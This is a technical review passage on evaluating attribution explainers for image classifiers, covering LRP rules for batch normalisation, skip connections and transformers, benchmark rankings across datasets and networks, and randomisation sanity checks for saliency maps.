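Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared merging batch normalisation layers with skipping them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They preferred the merged maps for convolutional networks. For fully connected MNIST networks with batch normalisation, neither option worked, and the maps highlighted the whole centre of the image. A similar network without the normalisation layers gave usable maps at almost the same accuracy (97.8% against 97.4%). They judged the maps by eye, expecting them to match what a person would mark,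 which is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured the effect on four ImageNet networks. They blurred regions in order of importance and recorded the average fall in the output, so a higher score is better. Their VGG-16 must be the later version with batch normalisation, because the original has no batch normalisation layers to merge.

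| Network | Excitation Backprop (z⁺ rule), before → after merging | LRP-α2β1, before → after | LRP-ε+, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

LRP-α2β1 gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones, and LRP-ε+ combines the ε rule with the z⁺ rule. Merging made little difference on VGG-16 and none on ResNet-18, but it doubled one score on DenseNet-121, where each layer feeds many later ones. On EfficientNet-B0, it moved LRP-α2β1 from first place to last. Merging doesn't change the function a network computes, so the ranking there depended on how the network was written. Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on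 the function.

### Skip connections

A ResNet is a stack of blocks. Each block computes a change to its input and adds that change to a copy of the input carried by the skip connection. In its backward pass, LRP has to split the relevance between the block and the skip connection.

Say a unit holds relevance 12, and its value of 2 is the sum of 3 from the skip connection and −1 from the block. The basic rule gives them 18 and −6. If the values were 3 and −2.9, it would give them 360 and −348, because it divides by their nearly cancelling sum. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, tried two splits that cannot blow up. An equal split gives 6 and 6. A split by absolute size gives 9 and 3:

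$$R_{\text{skip}} = R\,\frac{|h_{\text{skip}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}|+|h_{\text{block}}|}, \qquad R_{\text{block}} = R\,\frac{|h_{\text{block}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}|+|h_{\text{block}}|}$$

Both preserve the total, but both also credit the block with positive relevance although it lowered the unit's value.

On ResNet50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, the split by size reached an insertion score minus deletion score of 0.545, against 0.371 for Grad-CAM and 0.011 for standard LRP. The equal split reached 0.517, so the choice between the two matters little. Otsuki and colleagues also round the finished map to eight levels, which matters more. In a version that sent no relevance through the unchanged copies, this rounding alone raised the score from 0.376, barely above Grad-CAM, to 0.510.

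The method also uses the z⁺ rule in its convolutional and fully connected layers, which Sixt and colleagues had found to lose class information on ResNet-50. Insertion and deletion scores for one class per image would not reveal this loss. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) works on the same junction and reports artefacts in the map when the two branches return contributions of unequal size. It corrects this by rescaling each branch so that the total leaving it equals the total that entered.

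### Attention and layer normalisation

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. For a product $ab$, gradient × input assigns $ab$ to $a$ and another $ab$ to $b$, so it counts the product twice. DeepLIFT has the same weakness, and Ancona and colleagues showed that its scores no longer add up to the output when a network contains such products.

In a transformer, the new value $y_j$ for patch $j$ is a weighted sum over all patches:

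$$y_j = \sum_i x_i\,p_{ij}$$

The weight $p_{ij}$ comes from a softmax over scores that measure how well patch $i$'s key matches patch $j$'s query. Changing a patch therefore changes both its content $x_i$ and the weights. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient × input gains or loses relevance whenever content and matching scores vary together, which they usually do.

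Layer normalisation does more damage. It subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their spread, and it recalculates both for every image. Ali and colleagues derived the share of relevance that survives one such layer under gradient × input:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

After layer normalisation, doubling the input changes the output very little, so the gradient × input contributions nearly cancel out. The small remainder comes from $\epsilon$, a constant that only prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, the contributions to a normalised value add up to about one part in 100,000 of it. In a bias-free ReLU network, doubling the input doubles the output, and the contributions add up to the full output.

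Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the spread as constants while computing the explanation. Each layer then becomes linear, and LRP is again equivalent to gradient × input, but on the altered network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) confirms this for the normalisation rule. The equivalence from small ReLU networks therefore carries over to transformers in a modified form. But because the attention weights are held constant, the map cannot show why the network attended to one patch and not another.

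A later method, AttnLRP, keeps that information by also passing relevance through the softmax and the matching scores. It divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, which removes the double counting. *Playing the network backward* (2026) presents the two approaches as current alternatives, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that AttnLRP's softmax rule does not apply when the attention weights are treated as constants. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) reports, however, that constant weights preserved the total relevance substantially better than AttnLRP's full rule on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer.

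Newer transformers shrink the image in stages, restrict attention to small windows or replace the softmax. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied existing relevance rules to five such networks and used plain gradients where no rule existed. The total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep inside the network or grew to several times the class score. The maps still located objects well, because a map whose values sum to zero still has a highest point. Their method sorts every operation into four types (linear maps, products, normalisations and rearrangements) and gives each type one rule that preserves the total relevance. A new network needs a new rule only if it contains an operation outside these four types.

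Preserving the total is a minimum requirement, because a map that put the entire class score on one random pixel would also meet it. Nishankar and colleagues therefore compared their maps with sampled Shapley values as well. This is better evidence because they had not built the method to match those values.

### Where the proofs stop

Proposition 3 identifies explainers that must tie on certain networks. Where its conditions fail, the formulas show that two maps can differ, but not which will score better. For instance, no theorem connects the 97.8% gap on VGG16 to a deletion score. Picard and colleagues' proof about the best deletion order covers only a linear model. VGG16 and ResNet50 are nonlinear, so experiments are needed to find out which map scores better on them.

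One experiment held the task fixed and changed only the network. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network to recognise block shapes in noisy 64×64 images, and added a linear model for the simplest task. They then ran 16 explainers on images that all the models had classified correctly. The maps differed between networks in which shape pixels they marked and which background pixels they marked by mistake, even though the networks were about equally accurate in many cases. In one task, both got at least 99.9% right.

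Some of that disagreement may accurately reflect the networks, because two networks can reach the same answer from different pixels. A network can also use a background pixel to cancel out noise in the shape next to it. Clark and colleagues count highlighting such a pixel as a mistake, since on its own it carries no information about the label, but a map of what the network uses should include it. They also compared one fully connected design with one convolutional design, so their results cannot show which design feature made the maps differ.

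## The same explainers compared across datasets and networks

Three benchmark studies each ran a fixed set of explainers on many testbeds and checked whether the results held across them. Gevaert and colleagues found that scores vary so much between datasets that researchers should test explainers afresh for each application. Duan and colleagues found that rankings also change from network to network. By contrast, Klein and colleagues concluded in the same year that rankings usually carry over well between both datasets and networks.

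| | Gevaert and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Klein and colleagues, images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainers | 14 in 2022, 17 in 2024 | 8 | 17, of which 3 run only on transformers |
| Datasets | 8, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 4, including ImageNet | 3, including ImageNet |
| Networks | 3, one for each image size | 6 | 3 |
| Scores | 14 | deletion, in two orders | 20 |

Only the first benchmark includes MNIST or CIFAR-10, and none of them includes VGG16. The nearest substitute is VGG19 in the second.

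### From digits to photographs

Gevaert and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, which shows ten kinds of clothing in the same 28×28 greyscale format. They used ResNet20 for the 32×32 colour images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and ResNet18 for the 224×224 images of ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects) and Places-365 (scenes). They scored every explainer on 256 correctly classified images from each dataset.

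The basic comparison was with a map of random numbers. An explainer passed on a given score if it did significantly better than the random map (p < 0.01, corrected for the number of explainers). This test is easy to pass, especially on MNIST. A digit covers about a fifth of its image, so a map that traced the pen strokes would probably beat random numbers on most scores, whatever the network had learned. Gevaert and colleagues suggest an edge detector as a stricter baseline.

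On MNIST, most explainers passed on nearly every score. The 2022 version of the work by Gevaert and colleagues reported the same for FashionMNIST. The 2024 version, with three more explainers and a different statistical test, found a divide there. Several explainers did clearly worse than the rest:

- Grad-CAM and its relatives, the CAM methods
- guided backpropagation and deconvolution, an older method that blocks only the negative signals on the way back
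- SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which take the average and the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the explainers split into two groups, each better on some scores and worse on others. The first group produces coarse maps and consists of the CAM methods, LIME, KernelSHAP and XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image. The second produces fine-grained maps and consists of DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients. The same split appeared on all three sets of large photographs, where the datasets differed less from one another.

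Gevaert and colleagues scored the large photographs, but not the small datasets, on Impact Coverage, which adds a patch designed to change the classifier's answer and checks whether the map marks the patch. Coarse maps tended to score best, possibly because Impact Coverage treats the whole patch as equally important even if only a few of its pixels changed the answer. Making such patches required high-resolution images, so the small datasets lack a score on which coarse maps do well.

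DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP show the clearest reversal between datasets. DeepSHAP averages several runs of DeepLIFT, so it takes several times as much computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images for most scores. The two were much closer on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images for almost every score, so a researcher who compared them only there would conclude that the extra computation makes the maps worse. If the two methods were equally good, each would do better on about half of the 256 images, give or take three percentage points, so even 60% is well beyond chance.

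The randomisation test was another case in which results on MNIST were misleading. XRAI's inventors had run the test only on MNIST, and XRAI passed. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed that result but found that XRAI failed on other datasets. They counted a method as failing if its maps before and after randomising the weights had a rank correlation above 0.2 in absolute value. Guided backpropagation failed on every dataset, and the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients had low correlations on all of them, so testing these four methods on MNIST alone would have given the right answer.

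MNIST results can also look more certain than results on photographs. Gevaert and colleagues measured how consistently each score ranked the explainers from image to image, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Most scores gave their most consistent rankings on MNIST and FashionMNIST. High consistency on MNIST shows only that other MNIST digits would give a similar ranking, not that the ranking is reliable in general.

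### Class count or content

Moving from MNIST to ImageNet changes the image size, the number of classes, the content and the network at once. Some pairs of datasets in the benchmark differ in fewer ways.

| Pair | Pixels | Classes | Content | Network | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and FashionMNIST | same | same | digits, clothing | same design | several explainers did clearly worse on clothing |
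| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | same | 10, 100 | small photographs in both | same design | similar results |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | same | same | objects, house numbers | same design | different results |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 784, 1,024 | same | digits, objects | plain chain, ResNet20 | the coarse and fine groups separated |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 1,024, 50,176 | 10, 1,000 | photographs in both | ResNet20, ResNet18 | same separation, but DeepSHAP gained on DeepLIFT |

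In these comparisons, image content mattered more than the number of classes. The pattern stayed largely the same when the number of classes rose from 10 to 100, but it changed when the images showed house numbers (SVHN) instead of objects, even with the same number of pixels, number of classes and network design. On SVHN, the fine-grained explainers DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients beat the random map on every score. Fine-grained maps may suit digits because the evidence for a digit lies in its strokes, but the benchmark did not test this explanation.

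Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the split between coarse and fine maps is related to the complexity or dimensionality of the classification problem. Dimensionality alone cannot account for it, because SVHN and CIFAR-10 images have the same number of pixels and the split is clear only on CIFAR-10. Image size also probably doesn't explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has only 31% more pixels than an MNIST image, while the network changes from two convolutional layers to a 20-layer design with skip connections.

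The evidence on class count is weaker than it looks in the table. Gevaert and colleagues recorded logits, which avoids the softmax's dependence on the number of classes. A test that recorded probabilities might have shown a difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The comparison also includes at most 100 classes, a tenth of ImageNet's number, and uses one trained network per dataset.

A side experiment by Gevaert and colleagues suggests that the number of classes affects at least one kind of score. They trained fully connected networks on four tabular datasets, with two, two, three and six classes. Results were similar except on the Minimal Subset scores, which count how many features must be removed before the prediction changes. Those scores distinguished explainers from random maps much less well on the two datasets with two classes. With two classes, an empty input has about an even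 chance of getting the original label, in which case deleting features may never change the prediction. This is much less likely with ten classes.

Rao and colleagues tested explainers on composites of several images and found similar trends on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This suggests that some findings carry over between the two datasets, and it is consistent with the coarse and fine groups appearing on both. However, their test measures whether a map marks the right part of a composite, so it doesn't show whether a deletion test would rank the explainers in the same order. Explainers with adjacent ranks can also swap places even when the overall trends are similar, as DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP did.

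### Changing the network while keeping the images

Duan and colleagues compared eight explainers that work backwards through the network: the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, deconvolution, LRP and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. They removed pixels in both orders, measured the fall in the network's accuracy, and ranked the explainers by the area under the curve.

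They trained 13 of the 24 possible pairs of six networks and four datasets. For the correlations, they used the nine pairs that combine ResNet18, Inception-v4 and VGG19 with satellite images, food photographs and ImageNet. With two removal orders, these nine pairs allow 18 comparisons between networks on the same dataset and 18 between datasets with the same network design. They called a rank correlation strong above 0.8, moderate from 0.6 to 0.8, and weak below 0.6.

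| What changes | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Both strong correlations across networks were between ResNet18 and Inception-v4 on the food photographs. None of the 12 comparisons involving VGG19 was strong. This is the most relevant number in the benchmark for a field that relies on VGG16, because VGG19 has nearly the same design. The difference between 2 and 5 out of 18 is too small to show that changing the network matters more than changing the dataset.

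The rankings of individual explainers changed a lot between networks and datasets. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, LRP was the worst explainer for Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better for ResNet18 and VGG19 on the same images. Guided backpropagation did very well for VGG19 on ImageNet but came third from last for VGG19 on food images.

In the last row of the table, Duan and colleagues kept the network and the images the same and reversed only the order of removal, and the rankings still never correlated strongly. Some disagreement is legitimate, because the two orders test opposite ends of a map. But a ranking that changes this much on a single testbed is not a stable property of the explainers even there, so it is not surprising that the rankings in the other two rows fail to carry over from one testbed to another.

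Gevaert and colleagues found that the two orders of removal give largely redundant information. They based this on a correlation computed across images, as with replacement values, so the ranking of explainers can still change with the order.

Duan and colleagues also tested Remove and Debias (ROAD), a gentler way to remove pixels that replaces them with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings. They tested two networks, each on one dataset, with both orders of removal. All the correlations in these four cases remained moderate or weak, so crude replacement values do not fully explain the instability.

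Rankings changed little as a network trained. Duan and colleagues ranked the explainers on a ResNet18 for satellite images after 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training. The final ranking differed in only one respect from those at 100 and 150 rounds, and slightly more from the one at 50. This is evidence against random measurement error as the main reason rankings change between networks. But the four checkpoints come from one training run, and each later one builds on the weights of the one before, so they cannot show whether a second ResNet18, trained from different random starting weights, would give the same ranking.

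### Averaging over twenty scores

Klein and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and a vision transformer on each of their three image datasets. They computed 11 scores for faithfulness, six for robustness (whether the map stays the same after small changes to the image) and three for conciseness. Their image experiments alone cover 2,700 combinations of explainer, dataset, network and score, each with 50 images, for a total of 135,000 single results.

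Klein and colleagues took the median result for each combination, ranked the explainers separately on each score, and then compared average ranks. The averages differed little between datasets or between networks, except that those of the CAM methods and LRP varied more between networks. The table gives each explainer's place among the 14 that ran on all three networks, calculated from the published average ranks. Halves indicate ties.

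| Explainer | Faithfulness, convolutional networks | Faithfulness, transformer | Robustness, convolutional networks | Robustness, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 6.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 11 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| ScoreCAM | 5 | 4.5 | 8 | 5 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 13.5 | 2 | 11 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
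| LIME | 14 | 13.5 | 14 | 12.5 |

Klein and colleagues think the CAM methods vary because the last layers of different networks represent different things, and they recommend averaging the maps from several layers. LRP varies partly because it uses a different rule on the transformer, so their LRP result compares two versions of the method as well as two kinds of network.

They qualify their general finding by saying that a choice of explainer can carry over "if data dimensionality and characteristics are not too distinct". Rankings on 3D scans and point clouds differed substantially from those on images. 28×28 MNIST digits and 224×224 ImageNet photographs are arguably too distinct as well, so the benchmark gives little evidence that a ranking on MNIST would hold on ImageNet.

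### Why the two conclusions differ

The two papers disagree partly because they describe similar results differently. The correlation between the faithfulness rankings on the convolutional networks and on the transformer, calculated from the published average ranks, is 0.72. Klein and colleagues consider differences of this size minor, while Duan and colleagues would have called the same correlation moderate and not counted it as strong.

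The two benchmarks also differ in that Duan and colleagues compared rankings from a single deletion score, whereas Klein and colleagues compared averages over many scores. Averaging partly cancels out the peculiarities of each score, so an average can be steady even when the individual scores disagree. LRP, for example, came first of 17 explainers on one faithfulness score, which checks whether images with similar maps get the same label, but between 11th and 16th on each of the other ten. Its low average rank reflects those ten results but not its first place. Most papers that introduce an explainer report one or two scores, so Duan and colleagues' comparison is closer to ordinary practice.

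The number of explainers matters too. Two unrelated rankings of $n$ explainers have an average rank correlation of zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For eight explainers that is $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.38, and for 14 it is 0.28. A change in rank also affects the correlation more in a short list. If one of eight explainers drops from first place to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76, which is no longer strong on Duan and colleagues' scale. The same drop in a list of 14 leaves it at 0.96.

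Because only 2 of the 18 correlations exceeded 0.8, a researcher cannot rely on one network's ranking of these explainers to hold on another. The count doesn't show that the other 16 pairs of rankings were unrelated, since many may have been moderately correlated. Two unrelated rankings of eight explainers would correlate above 0.8 only about 1% of the time, so even two such correlations in 18 comparisons are more than expected by chance.

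Which explainers are in the list makes a further difference. A few that always do badly, or always do well, push the correlation up even if everything in between is shuffled. Klein and colleagues' average ranks allow a check on this, by leaving explainers out and ranking the remaining ones again:

| Explainers included | Number | Correlation for faithfulness | Correlation for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
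| All that ran on every network | 14 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Without the CAM methods and LRP | 10 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Without LIME and KernelSHAP | 12 | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Only those that Duan and colleagues also tested | 6 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

The second row shows that the rankings agree well without the two exceptions. The third row leaves out LIME and KernelSHAP, which rank at or near the bottom on every network. Without them, the agreement on faithfulness is weak and the agreement on robustness disappears. Klein and colleagues ran both methods with only 10 altered images per explanation, which is too few to determine importance values for the 196 patches in each photograph. Both methods would therefore probably have done badly on any network, and some of the stability in the ranking may come from the small number of samples.

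The last row uses the six explainers common to both benchmarks, and its correlation of 0.60 is on the border between weak and moderate. This figure is rough, because with six explainers chance alone produces a standard deviation of 0.45. It also compares convolutional networks with a transformer, a larger change than any that Duan and colleagues made. Still, much of the contrast between the two papers fades when one compares the same explainers and describes equal correlations in the same words.

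Duan and colleagues' own overall ranking suggests which parts of an order are likely to hold. For each pair of explainers they took the share $P$ of the 26 test cases in which one beat the other, and then gave every explainer a score $\kappa$ such that the differences match the log-odds as well as possible:

$$\kappa_1 - \kappa_2 = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.32 |
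| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap of 0.25 between the top two implies that gradient × input would beat integrated gradients in about 56% of cases. The gap between gradient × input and deconvolution implies that gradient × input would beat deconvolution in more than 99%. If a new explainer scores slightly ahead of integrated gradients on one network, that is therefore little evidence that it will do so on the next. A finding that deconvolution is far behind probably does generalize to other networks.

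The combined rankings of two large benchmarks can disagree. Gradient × input ranks first in Duan and colleagues' list but tenth of 14 for faithfulness on Klein and colleagues' convolutional networks. Results also conflict on IROF, the superpixel version of deletion. Grad-CAM scored clearly worse than DeepSHAP on it in Gevaert and colleagues' ImageNet trial, but in Klein and colleagues' image results the three CAM methods ranked first to third and DeepSHAP fourth. The networks, datasets and details of the score all differed, so it is impossible to tell which caused the reversal.

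### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of image size, class count or network design. Gevaert and colleagues changed the network whenever they changed the image size. Duan and colleagues tested three networks on each of three datasets, but the datasets differ in both content and class count (45, 101 and 1,000), and the networks differ in depth, connections and much else. Klein and colleagues have the same problem, with 4, 45 and 1,000 classes. Neither Duan's nor Klein's benchmark includes small images.

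These studies also don't measure how much a ranking varies by chance. Klein and colleagues state that they did not retrain their networks from different starting weights, and Duan and colleagues' checkpoints come from a single training run. If two ResNet18s trained in the same way gave rankings with a correlation of only 0.7, a correlation of 0.7 between ResNet18 and VGG19 would not be evidence that the difference in design affects the ranking.

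A crossed experiment would change one thing at a time and include every combination:

| Factor | Levels | How to change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 32×32, 64×64, 224×224 | shrink the same ImageNet photographs |
| Number of classes | 10, 100, 1,000 | merge the labels into broader groups and keep all the photographs |
| Network design | with and without skip connections | keep the depth and the number of channels |
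| Training run | 5 per combination | start from new random weights |

This comes to 90 networks. The correlation between rankings from repeated runs of one combination would show the highest agreement to expect between different combinations. If that correlation is 0.85, and rankings from networks that differ only in image size also correlate at 0.85, then image size does not affect the ranking. A correlation of 0.4 would mean that it has a large effect. A smaller version, with two levels of each of the first three factors and three runs per combination, would need 24 networks.

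Merging labels is better than picking ten of the thousand classes, because picking ten would also cut the number of training photographs to about a hundredth. Shrinking a photograph removes detail as well as pixels. Enlarging the shrunken photographs back to 224×224 would separate these two effects, since the enlarged copy has 49 times as many pixels as the 32×32 version but no more detail. Enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures in the same way would also let VGG16 run on them without losing its last layers.

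Content is harder to vary alone, because an image's subject can't be changed while everything else stays the same. The closest option is to compare datasets matched on the other factors, as MNIST and FashionMNIST are, using several of each kind so that the result does not depend on one dataset. The scoring would also have to stay fixed, with the same share of pixels removed in the same number of steps for every combination. The experiment should record both logits and probabilities, because the number of classes directly affects only the probabilities. Using more than eight explainers would help, if each gets enough samples to work properly and the analysis also reports the correlation without the ones that always come last.

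## Tests in which the right answer is known

In benchmarks on ordinary photographs, the right explanation is unknown. Other experiments change the network or the images so that at least part of the right answer is certain. The best known is the randomisation test, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. The explanation maps should then change.

### Replacing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the test on a pretrained Inception v3 for ImageNet and on small networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST. For each small dataset, they used a fully connected network and a convolutional one. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 channels and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. In the main version of the test, they randomised the layer nearest the output first and worked back towards the input until no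 learned weights remained, which took 17 steps on Inception v3. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If an explainer produces the same maps for this network as for a properly trained one, the maps cannot show what connects the images to their labels.

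| Explainer | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changed | map changed |
| Grad-CAM | map changed | map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | map stayed almost the same | map still covered most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | signs changed, outline remained | signs changed, outline remained |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed the weight test. The mixed result in the last row comes from multiplying by the input. For example, a digit's strokes might cover a fifth of the image, with stroke pixels at 1 and the background at 0. If a researcher multiplies this image by two unrelated sets of random gradients and ignores the signs, the two products have a rank correlation of 0.98, because both rank every stroke pixel above the background. With the signs, the correlation is about zero. Integrated gradients can therefore pass or fail on MNIST depending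 on whether the researcher takes absolute values before computing the correlation.

Guided backpropagation's maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network at all. Adebayo and colleagues explain how a network with random weights can produce edges too. They consider a network with a single 3×3 filter $w$, followed by ReLUs whose outputs add up to the class score. Its gradient is

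$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} w_{pq}\,a_q$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3×3 block of positions around pixel $p$, $w_{pq}$ is the filter weight that links the pixel to the ReLU at position $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if that ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. In an evenly coloured area, all nine ReLUs around a pixel are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge some are on and some are off, and the values differ. The edges therefore show up whatever the filter has learned.

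### A digit with nothing beside it

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that an explainer can produce similar maps for a trained and a random network without being faulty. An MNIST image contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit, which the trained network also uses. A good explainer would then mark the digit for both networks and fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a milder version of the same problem on ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and in the middle.

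They put the objection in causal terms. The task $T$ determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images $X$ the researcher explains. The map $S$ depends on both the image and the network $M$. This creates an indirect path between network and map, $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$, which can distort a comparison of trained and random networks. Their remedy is to average the comparison over several tasks in which the image could occur:

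$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

$M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. Strictly, the original test already blocks the indirect path, because both networks receive the same image. Averaging still makes sense, because each task gives a different trained network, and an explainer that ignores the weights should fail to distinguish any of them from a random one.

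Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the trained network should look somewhere else:

- **Half-deleted digits.** They erased the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell erased images from intact ones. They then explained its output for ordinary, intact digits.
- **Digits with added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
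- **Pairs of objects.** They placed two small ImageNet pictures together, one from a group of five classes such as espresso and banana, the other from a second group such as baboon and payphone. A pretrained ResNet18, trained further on these pairs, learned to name the object from the first group with an accuracy of about 0.77, where guessing would give 0.2.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed in all three experiments. Given a picture of an espresso beside one of a baboon, both methods marked only the espresso when applied to the trained network. They marked both pictures when applied to a random ResNet18 or to the pretrained one before the extra training.

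The first two experiments used MNIST digits and a small convolutional network, so the difficulty with MNIST was at least partly in the task. Adding a second object removes much of that difficulty without making the images larger or the training slow. But the evidence consists of example maps for two explainers, which the reader has to compare by eye. It also does not rule out a fault that Sixt and colleagues measured in guided backpropagation, which gives nearly the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain. The ResNet18 never had to classify the baboon, so its lower layers may have stopped responding to baboons, and the map would then change even if the explainer ignored the class. Explaining the class of each object in turn, on a network that has to recognise both, would test for this fault directly.

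Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that an explanation must depend on the network, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to choose between explainers, since both explainers they tested met it once the task was suitable.

### Noise passes the test

A map of pure random noise changes completely every time someone computes it, so it passes the randomisation test perfectly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two maps are. One of its factors is

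$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps the gradient and gradient × input for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

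Randomising the upper layers first causes a second problem, because the lower layers still work and whatever they ignored remains irrelevant. When Binder and colleagues randomised a VGG16 above its twelfth layer, its LRP maps still left out the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the stronger group happens to raise the next unit's input, the weaker group raises it more in only about 3% of random draws. In a ResNet34, a skip connection carried the old signal past a randomised layer near the output, and the pattern of the 1,000 logits barely changed, so a faithful map should barely change either.

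Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in the randomisation test, but clearly better when the team replaced the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. This conflict depends on the testbed. In Duan and colleagues' combined deletion ranking, gradient × input came first and guided backpropagation came sixth of eight. Several members of Binder's team invented LRP, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the argument about noise does not depend on either ranking.

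They recommend using the test only to check whether the weights affect a map at all, not to rank explainers that pass. In the published 2023 version, which is milder than the preprint, Binder and colleagues warn only that the test "can be overinterpreted" when researchers treat it as a primary criterion.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first revision averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises from the bottom up. The averaging made gradient maps look more alike before and after randomisation, as expected if noise had been helping them pass the test. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two explainers shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for roughly a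 tenth of the gap.

The second revision does not compare two maps at all. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when every layer is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the importance values, which is high when the values spread evenly over many levels. Hedström and colleagues applied the test to ten explainers on four testbeds (LeNet on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, and VGG16 and ResNet18 on ImageNet), and no explainer was best on all four.

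The test is still used, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it and its revisions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing it necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and cites the test's known shortcomings, but still treats it as a useful extra diagnostic. For SplitLRP, one of the paper's own explainers, the maps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The unchanged lower layers would explain some similarity, but they hardly explain why the maps don't depend on the classification layers at all.

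### A digit beside a decoy

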